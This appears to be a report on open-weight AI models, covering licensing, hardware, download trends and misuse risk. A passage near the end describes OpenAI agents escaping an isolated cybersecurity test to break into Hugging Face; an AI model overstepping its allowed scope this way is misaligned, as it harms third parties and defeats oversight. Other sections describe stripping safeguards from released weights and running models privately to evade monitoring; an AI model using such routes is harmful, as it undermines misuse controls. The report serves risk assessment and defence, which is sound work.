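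Other open models limit how much a developer can demand. If Moonshot asked for too much, hosts could promote a model with an Apache or MIT licence, and large customers could rent chips and run K3 themselves. The new terms can therefore keep the price of one model up until a freely licensed model does the same work about as well. They weaken the claim that running a given open model is a commodity business more than the claim that a given level of ability becomes a commodity after some months.

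### Who can enforce a licence?

Normally only the developer can enforce its licence, so a host that has signed an agreement with Moonshot usually cannot sue a competitor that has not signed one.

The developer's legal position is also uncertain. Copyright protects works that people create, but a computer sets the weights during training, so lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers them. A licence can also work as a contract, but only with people who have accepted it, and those who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent had not. Meta could still send takedown requests, and websites often remove files without waiting for a court ruling.

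The terms for large hosts are probably the easiest to enforce. These companies advertise the models they offer, so Moonshot can see who is selling K3, and they want good relations with the developer of the next popular model. They also have money and a reputation to lose in a lawsuit, although Moonshot, which is Chinese, might have to sue in a foreign court. LLaMA's research-only rule was much harder to enforce because it had to bind everyone who had a copy.

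Rules about labels and banned uses can be hard to enforce. A company can fine-tune a model, rename it and leave off the label, and the original developer then has to prove where the weights came from. Meta's ban on military use is even harder to enforce, because an army can run the model on its own computers, where Meta can't see how it is used.

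## Who can use released weights, and who depends on whom?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running the largest ones takes a server with eight or more of the newest chips. Far fewer organisations can train such a model, so most people who adapt models depend on a small number of companies. Until 2025 the leading companies were mostly American or European, but since then the main supplier has been the Chinese company Alibaba.

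### What can people do with weights that a paid service does not allow?

A company that runs a model itself can keep its data and its clients' documents private, because it does not have to send them to an AI developer. According to a forum post by CiotBSD, PwC fine-tuned an open model on financial language and runs it on its own hardware for hundreds of clients.

People can also use downloaded models without an internet connection. Mozilla describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis in places with no signal. Their model recognises images and is much smaller than a chatbot, but a language model that fits on a laptop also works offline.

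Commercial suppliers have little reason to serve small languages. Te reo Māori has almost no commercial market, so a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds its own speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions a similar effort for African languages, the Masakhane project.

Access to a model's internals helps both researchers and engineers. Researchers comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, for example, had to examine the weight matrices. To make Kimi K3 faster, engineers at Inferact, which works on the free model-running program vLLM, trained a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead from K3's internal calculations. K3 then checks all the predictions in one pass. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that this raised the speed for a single user from 118 tokens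 a second to 370. Outsiders could not have done this with a closed model, because paid services do not reveal those calculations.

A saved copy of the weights never changes, so researchers can repeat an experiment years later if they also keep the software and settings. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) mentions that vLLM's automatic tests still download OPT-125M, the smallest of the models Meta released in 2022. The supplier also cannot take back a saved copy, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked.

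Open models offer privacy and control, but the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes a significant share of their growth to low cost. Customers who mainly want a low price usually rent an open model from a host, which gives them less privacy and control than running it themselves.

| | Closed service | Open model from a host | Open model on the user's own computers |
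|---|---|---|---|
| Data stays with the user | No | No | Yes |
| Works offline | No | No | Yes |
| User can retrain the model | Within the developer's limits | Within the host's limits | Yes, if the licence allows |
| User can study the internals | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Same version stays available | Until the developer retires it | While some host offers it | Yes |

Someone who rents an open model can still download the weights and move elsewhere if the host drops the model or raises its price.

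### Running the largest models

Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so the weights alone would need at least nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each (1,560 ÷ 192 = 8.1). According to vLLM, the practical minimum is 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or two standard servers. K3 just fits on a single server with eight B300 chips, which have more memory.

One reason for the difference is that the software copies some parts of the model to every chip instead of splitting them. AMD (2026) calculated that K3 would take up 205 gigabytes on each of eight MI355X chips, compared with 195 if it were split evenly.

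The chips also need memory for the text they are processing. One conversation of the maximum length, about a million tokens, takes roughly another 15 gigabytes on each chip. An MI355X has about 309 gigabytes, so by these figures the whole server can hold about seven such conversations at once, and fewer after other overheads.

Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips for a commercial service, according to Northflank, a cloud company that helps customers install the model. A single user would leave that many chips idle most of the time, but a host can keep them busy by serving thousands of people, so most people who want K3 will rent access from a host.

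### What runs on one graphics card?

Smaller models are much easier to run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. EXAONE 4.0's 32 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes, half the card's memory, when quantized to four bits each.

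Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in real use than on benchmarks. Few people own a $2,500 graphics card, so models of this size are less accessible than Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) implies when it describes models that run on a personal computer as "accessible for billions of people".

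Users give up some ability when they run a model on less hardware. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fitted on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. K3 was only three points behind the leader, so Mozilla must have meant a smaller server than the newest eight-chip machines.

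Most downloads are of models far smaller than any of these. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, about a sixteenth of the size of LLaMA-7B. Their data cover every kind of model, including small ones that only sort text or images, but the pattern fits their explanation that a few users with a lot of computing power have moved to huge models while most have not.

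### Why do fewer open models reach production?

In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of those who used open models, 51% had them in production, meaning in a finished product or service, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. That 12-point gap comes from SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. Mozilla published the obstacles that developers named:

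| Obstacle | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |
| No major obstacle | 12% |

Privacy is a reason to choose open models, but it is also a common obstacle, because a company that runs its own model has to secure the system and prove to auditors that it has done so. Mozilla notes that closed suppliers include standard assurances by default, such as compliance with HIPAA, the US law on health data.

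Mozilla and SlashData conclude that the main obstacle to using open models in production is a lack of good tools for running them rather than a lack of money. Their main evidence is that the share of closed-model users in production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share of open-model users in production stays between 53% and 57%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would do better than small ones with open models too.

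The explanation about tools is reasonable, though cost was still the most common complaint. Mozilla also compared developers who had given up on open models with those still using them. Both groups mentioned cost about equally often, but those who had given up were more likely to mention operational problems, which supports the explanation. However, half of all the developers used both open and closed models. Some may have experimented with an open model and then chosen a closed one for the finished product because it suited the job better.

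### Who supplies the weights?

Lambert and Brand tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models from Hugging Face and grouped them by where the developer is headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and the gap then grew quickly.

| Region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
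| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Alibaba accounts for most of China's lead in downloads. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026. Without them, China's total would have been about 208 million, less than a third of the American total.

Qwen is even more dominant among derivatives. Its share of new derivatives had grown from 1% to 69% by February 2026, making up almost all of China's 70% that month. The February figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released a new generation, Qwen3.5, that month, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025.

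Alibaba achieved this mainly with small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. DeepSeek leads among models with over 250 billion weights, with 47% of downloads.

Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58% in January 2024, when Mistral's early models were popular, to 4% in February 2026. Mistral is still releasing large models, and in October 2026 it published the weights of the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

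### What does a download count measure?

Lambert and Brand's figures count requests to Hugging Face for a model's files, whether a person or a program makes them. A bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one download, while a programmer's test system that fetches a small model every night adds 365 a year, even if nobody reads the output. Such counts favour small models, which programmers often use in tests, over large ones that hosts download once.

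Download counts also miss copies from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, and they can understate how much a model is used. Within about a month of its release in December 2025, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was processing 27% of the tokens that OpenRouter's leading open models handled, without a comparable number of downloads. A running total never falls, so Meta's Llama models still had the second-highest total in March 2026, long after developers had begun to prefer Qwen.

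Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal records to remove some of this noise. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, and ignored downloads of models more than a year old. They also covered image, audio and video models.

Under these stricter rules, they still found China ahead of the United States. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. Both shares are low because most downloads went to individuals and online groups, many of whom publish altered copies of other developers' models. The two studies differ on the size of China's lead, but both show it emerging in 2025. Lambert and Brand found the same shift in OpenRouter's usage data.

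### How concentrated is the ecosystem?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H is 0.25 when four suppliers have 25% each, 0.52 when one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, and 1 when there is a monopoly.

Longpre and colleagues found that the concentration of Hugging Face downloads fell sharply and then began to rise again in 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40% to 60% of downloads. The image generator Stable Diffusion then attracted thousands of hobbyists, who published their own versions in particular artistic styles. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% through 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individuals with no listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%. The recent increase came from DeepSeek and Qwen, which together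 received 14% of downloads of the newest models.

These figures depend on who is credited with downloads of an altered model. If an online group quantizes a Qwen model and 1,000 people download the result, those downloads could be credited to the group, which made the file, or to Alibaba, which did nearly all the training. Three groups that mainly convert models into more convenient formats received over 22% of recent downloads, so crediting them makes the ecosystem look less concentrated than it is.

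When Longpre and colleagues credited the developer of the original model, the share held by developers outside the top 20 still grew from about 20% to over 50%, so the spread was real. But their data include many kinds of model that cost far less to train than a large language model. Among derivatives of language models, Qwen's 69% share in February 2026 alone adds 0.48 to the index, almost as much as all four suppliers together in the lopsided example above.

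### Did power spread, or did it move?

More people can now adapt models, and outsiders can even improve the software for a model they could never afford to train. Moonshot published a fast program for part of Kimi K3's attention mechanism, and the programmer Shikhar Mishra then made it faster on Nvidia's H100 chips. Within a day, vLLM's developers had tested Mishra's changes on newer chips and begun building on them.

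The power to train strong base models has mostly moved from one small group of companies to another. *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (Stasenko, 2026) argues that this makes open models unlike open source software. Programmers could write software on their own laptops and so owned everything they needed, whereas people who adapt language models depend on a company choosing to publish its weights under a permissive licence.

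A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, also releases the weights, data and code for its OLMo models. But the institute's models had only 14.8 million downloads by March 2026, about 1.6% of Qwen's total. The share of downloads going to models with publicly available training data fell from 79% in 2022 and earlier to about 40% in 2025, so outsiders have less of what they would need to rebuild a popular model.

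People who have already downloaded a model depend on the company that released it mainly for the next one, and they have changed suppliers quickly in the past. Mistral's models were the basis for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, before developers moved to Meta's and then to Alibaba's. Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, calls the licence "the whole fragility" of the arrangement, but that is too strong for models people have already downloaded.

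But each time, another company was already giving away a better model. Alibaba already keeps some models closed. If it stopped publishing weights and nobody replaced it, developers could keep adapting the existing Qwen models, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every month.

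## What misuse controls are lost when weights are released?

The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these controls over any copy that someone runs on their own computers. The extra harm depends on what people could already do with other tools. By late 2026, the evidence of added risk was strongest in cybersecurity and much weaker in biology.

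### What the operator of a closed service can do

A closed service has several layers of safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, and separate programs check what users send and what the model writes. The operator also keeps records, which can reveal abuse that no single message shows. For example, programmers routinely look for flaws in software, but an account that probes hundreds of other organisations' systems in one night is suspicious, and the operator can close it. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the operator can fix the problem for every customer at once.

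Apart from refusals, these controls work only because requests pass through the operator's computers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that people can run released weights on their own machines, on rented cloud machines or through a host, and that the developer does not normally see the requests. Refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but users can train them out.

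| Control | Closed service | Open model from a host | Open model on the user's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes | Yes, unless someone has removed them | Until the user removes them |
| Filtering requests and answers | Yes | If the host chooses | No |
| Watching for patterns of abuse | Yes | If the host chooses | No |
| Closing accounts | Yes | Yes, but the customer can go to another host | No |
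| Correcting a faulty safeguard | For everyone at once | If the host installs the correction | If the user installs it |
| Withdrawing the model | Yes | One host at a time | No |

Hosts matter more for the largest models, because few people can run a model the size of Kimi K3 themselves. A developer could ask hosts to monitor use, or require it in the licence. But a host that filters strictly may lose customers to one that does not, and a company that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer is running.

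### Why a release cannot be reversed

LLaMA was the first well-known case of a developer being unable to withdraw released weights. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could not remove the copies people had already saved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that after a release, a developer's options for monitoring users, improving safeguards and withdrawing the model are "lost permanently".

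A developer therefore has to judge the risk before it knows everything the model can do. Tests at release may underestimate the model's capabilities, because people can improve it afterwards, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Outsiders would rarely have Moonshot's skill or computing power, but they can try for as long as they like, and methods and tools will keep improving. The developer of a closed model can run new tests as methods improve and tighten its safeguards.

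The danger from a released model can also fall over time, because the weights stay the same while other people repair the software that an attacker might target. A few years after release, the model may be much less useful to attackers, at least against systems whose owners install updates.

### Marginal risk

A released model can give harmful advice without adding much danger, if the same advice is easy to find on the web. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools:

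marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

They recommend working through each threat separately:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
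6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found that six had left steps incomplete. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of using AI to find security flaws in software. Attackers, whether lone hackers, small groups or governments, already had automatic tools for this, and could look for a single flaw while defenders had to deal with all of them. Defenders already protected their systems in layers so that one flaw would not be enough, and many companies paid outsiders to report problems. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had automated this search with an open model. They also expected defenders to benefit from the same models,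 since defenders have better access to their own systems, and they concluded that the marginal risk was low.

The method can also count against release, as Kapoor and colleagues found for fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images for years with ordinary editing software, but open image generators made it much easier for non-experts and had already led to real cases of harm. The generators could run on a phone or laptop, so withdrawing them was hopeless, and the best defence was to stop people from distributing the images.

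Their low estimate for software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

### Many small steps

The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. If each developer compares its model only with the last open release, every release can look harmless while the total risk becomes large. For example, if each release raises the expected harm from some threat by 10%, eight releases more than double it (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1).

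Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers trained a version for misuse to see how dangerous it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reported that this version might slightly exceed existing open models in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

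Open models' cyber abilities can advance quickly. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, GLM-5.2 was the open model with the strongest cyber abilities in June 2026, and Kimi K3 then surpassed it. By September, CAISI was describing GLM-5.3 as the strongest.

Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, such as the same model offered only as a closed service. The last open release is the right baseline for a developer that wants to know what its own decision will change, since nobody can withdraw the earlier models. A government deciding whether to permit open releases in general needs a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before any capable open models existed. A developer can use both, and a large difference between the two results would show that small increases in risk from successive releases were adding up.

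### The Firefox experiment

The strongest recent evidence of added risk comes from Epoch AI. Mozilla publishes the source code of its Firefox browser, including security fixes that have not yet reached users. Anyone who understands a fix can learn about the flaw while people are still using the old version. Exploiting the flaw in that interval used to take scarce expertise and a lot of time.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry report that GLM-5.3, working on its own, exploited all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, each time building a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Firefox is updated weekly, so an attacker working at that speed would have had several days to use the exploit.

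The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, or over $16,000 for each version. That is too much for most amateurs, but not for an organised criminal group, which could then attack each new version for about $1,000. Epoch also spent around $100,000 on similar but failed attempts against Google Chrome. It ran all the tests offline, and makes no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

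Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had already done similar work. Anthropic had it build attacks from 18 Firefox repairs, and it succeeded with eight. The two results don't show which model is better, because GLM-5.3 needed only one successful attack per version and could choose among many repairs. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, while anyone could use GLM-5.3. The release of GLM-5.3 therefore mainly changed who could build such attacks, and assessments of marginal risk should include that change.

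Epoch ran GLM-5.3 through commercial services, and none of them, including Z.ai's own, blocked the work. Hosts could have monitored for this kind of abuse, so the release is only partly responsible for the result. An attacker could still avoid better monitoring by running the model on private machines.

Closed models are safer only if their safeguards work. Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but AISI also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

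Low prices may add to the risk by letting attackers try more often. At the time's prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, and the simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack.

More complex attacks are still difficult for open models. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

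### What have attackers done with open models?

Investigators have found criminals and spies using open models, though it is harder to tell how much the models helped. In September 2026 Google's threat researchers said they suspected a group linked to China of breaking into other organisations' cloud accounts to run an open-weight model. If Google is right, this hid the group's activity from the companies that monitor commercial models, as The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) notes.

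The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malicious software. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) adds that TeamT5 could not always identify which model the groups used, although DeepSeek's were popular. The increase may have had other causes, such as new orders or more staff. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so some of the hackers may have used its service rather than the weights.

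*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a man in Zhuhai, China, connected a DeepSeek model to an agent that searched for weaknesses in organisations' systems and tried to exploit them. The agent's autonomous attempts failed. The man stole some data manually but did not gain full control of any intended target. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who investigated the case, were more worried by how quickly he was improving his tools than by the damage.

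A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). This is evidence of interest, but people on such forums often exaggerate, and the discussion does not show that anyone completed an attack.

### Biological weapons

Researchers have found less evidence that open models add to biological risk. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and one by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. Neither found that language models gave people significantly more of the information needed for a biological attack than the internet alone did. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker would also need materials and practical skill.

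A later trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested practical skill by giving 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and letting half of them use language models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, far too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the novices with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

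Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If those models had been open-weight, users could have removed the safeguards.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and open models have since surpassed them in general ability. The marginal risk may have risen as a result, but no published trial of comparable quality has tested the open models of late 2026. A small chance of very large harm also matters more with open weights, because nobody can withdraw the model if the first estimate of the risk proves too low.

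### Closed models cause harm too

Defenders of open releases reply that keeping weights private does not prevent misuse. Google's researchers found a Chinese-aligned espionage group using Gemini, Google's closed model, to develop malware. The attacker in Zhuhai tried Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex alongside the open models. Other attackers steal companies' passwords and keys for closed models, so the operator may think it is serving a legitimate customer.

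This reply shows that closed safeguards often fail, so the marginal risk of a release is smaller than if they always worked. But operators of closed models can learn from these failures, close the accounts involved and strengthen the filters. Google could study how the espionage group used Gemini because the requests went through its own service.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents were OpenAI's. They were taking part in a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated. Their weights were private and no criminal had obtained them, but this did not protect Hugging Face.

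### Defenders benefit from open models too

Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and first tried leading models through commercial services. The services' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and completed in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

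Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a reason to emphasise their benefits. Its account is still a good example of a drawback of strict filters that misuse tests do not measure. The company advises other organisations to have a capable model they can run themselves ready before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial services. Providers could also reduce the problem by approving investigators in advance.

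Closed models have helped defenders on a larger scale. Fasano and colleagues report that selected organisations given Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In April 2026, Mozilla used an early version to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. Its technology chief, Bobby Holley, said defenders finally had "a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). One of the flaws listed in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) was 20 years old.

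Six months later, GLM-5.3 could still attack six new versions of Firefox. Finding old flaws had not solved the problem that fixes were published before users received them. Epoch told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that helped the attacks succeed, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October. Epoch also advised software developers to keep security fixes private until they can release them to users, and to release them faster.

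### How long do defenders have to prepare?

Defenders have a chance to act between when a closed model gains a dangerous ability and when an open model matches it. AISI calls this gap "preparation time". In cybersecurity, open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in October 2026.

Only part of that time is useful. Suppose a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw in January and an open model can do so in July. A software company with early access to the closed model might find its flaws in February and release fixes in March. Customers who install the fixes by May are protected two months before the open model can find the flaws. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year may still be exposed in July, and a small company without early access may not have started looking for flaws by then.

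The developer of an open model can keep control over access for a while by delaying publication of the weights. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It delayed the weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai had the same control over access as the developer of a closed model until it published the weights later in August.

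The same preparation time helps less where defences take longer to build. A browser company can repair a flaw within days, but developing a vaccine or replacing a power station's control systems can take years. A leak or theft could also cut the preparation time short, as happened when LLaMA's weights leaked a week after their release to researchers.

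## Can safeguards survive in released weights?

Developers can make some dangerous abilities hard to restore, but nobody has found a way to make restoring them impossible. The most durable method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training text, which works much better for specialised biology than for hacking. In 2025, few developers of popular open models reported doing more than that before release, though Z.ai and DeepSeek published fuller plans in late 2026.

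The aim is a model that stays unhelpful for a few dangerous tasks even after someone retrains it, but remains good at everything else. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only make them harder to remove. Resistance is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how much data and computing someone needs to restore a dangerous ability.

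A model's safeguards have to be removed only once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a skilled team can strip them out and publish the result for people who could not have done it themselves. Thousands of text models altered in this way already exist. Making one model's safeguards hard to remove also achieves little if an equally capable open model lacks that protection, because attackers will use that model instead.

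### Leaving dangerous material out of the training text

Training a model to stop refusing a task is easier than teaching it a task it never learned. Data filtering relies on this difference by removing dangerous material before training, so that later fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to bring back.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models had 6.9 billion weights, about the size of the smallest LLaMA. The researchers wanted them to know nothing about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

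They first had a language model list terms common in such work, like "pathogen", and flagged documents containing at least two of them. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a short final stage. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless, so only 5.0% of that stage's documents were removed. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

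The group tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Many of these were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version.

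The group then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps (each step adjusts the weights once) on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The models substantially resisted throughout, withstanding over ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose safeguards the group had added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in school and college biology or in unrelated abilities such as common-sense reasoning. But they left virology and medical genetics out of these general tests because the subjects overlap with the material they had filtered out. A virologist might well find the filtered models worse.

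### How expensive is it to undo the filtering?

Retraining for 10,000 steps required little computing power. It took 17 hours on two chips and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

They think good data would be harder to get. The biology text they used was a fairly harmless substitute, taken from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Collecting truly dangerous material would take more expertise. They guess that collecting it might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, though nobody has measured how the effort put into such data affects the result.

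Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing material. The group wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason. A model that searches the web could find such material itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, an attacker could find it without a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that knows the field might find and combine sources better than one that doesn't, just as human experts search their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

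### Does it work in larger models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size, and the evidence from stronger ones is mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability but did not have its biology text halved, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. A model may still learn enough from half of a large collection, so this result is stronger evidence against using less biology text than against removing a whole subject.

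Research from 2026 gives some reason for optimism. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Rathi and Radford that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger language models than in smaller ones. But their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which could preserve more of the harmless text.

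Developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering their training data. The makers of Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that further training may recover harmful abilities in such models.

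### Rare knowledge and general skills

Filtering training data works best on facts that appear in a small share of documents. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing a whole field of science can give lasting protection, while removing a narrow topic does not. Filtering out abusive text has not given lasting protection either, and in some experiments it made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise knowledge to help with dangerous biology but very little to be rude or to comply with a harmful request.

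Filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing hacking. Attackers find flaws in a program using largely the same knowledge that programmers need to repair them, and that knowledge is spread throughout ordinary text about software. Removing all of it would ruin the model for programming, one of the main things people pay for.

A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks can also grow as its other skills improve. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber abilities had developed faster than expected. The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2, released two months earlier.

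### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) proposes a training method that simulates an attack by retraining the model towards the forbidden task, then adjusts the original weights so that such retraining makes less progress. It uses other examples to preserve the model's normal abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues applied the method to weapons-related knowledge and to refusals, and reported that it was the first to withstand their tests.

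Casper and colleagues later found that inventors of such methods often report far more resistance to tampering than outside testers can confirm, and that the more durable methods tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including one that Tamirisa's group had protected, and concluded that current defences of this type largely fail. One likely reason is that developers train a model against a narrow range of attacks, while a real attacker can try others.

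Removing knowledge from a model after pretraining seems to be as hard as adding it, which Gudibande and colleagues found difficult. Safeguards added late mostly hide what the model knows, and further training can uncover it.

These safeguards may still be useful alongside filtering. O'Brien and colleagues combined data filtering with a technique that scrambles a model's internal calculations on dangerous subjects. This made it harder for the model to use dangerous material supplied in a prompt, though none of their combinations withstood every attack.

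### Testing the worst case before release

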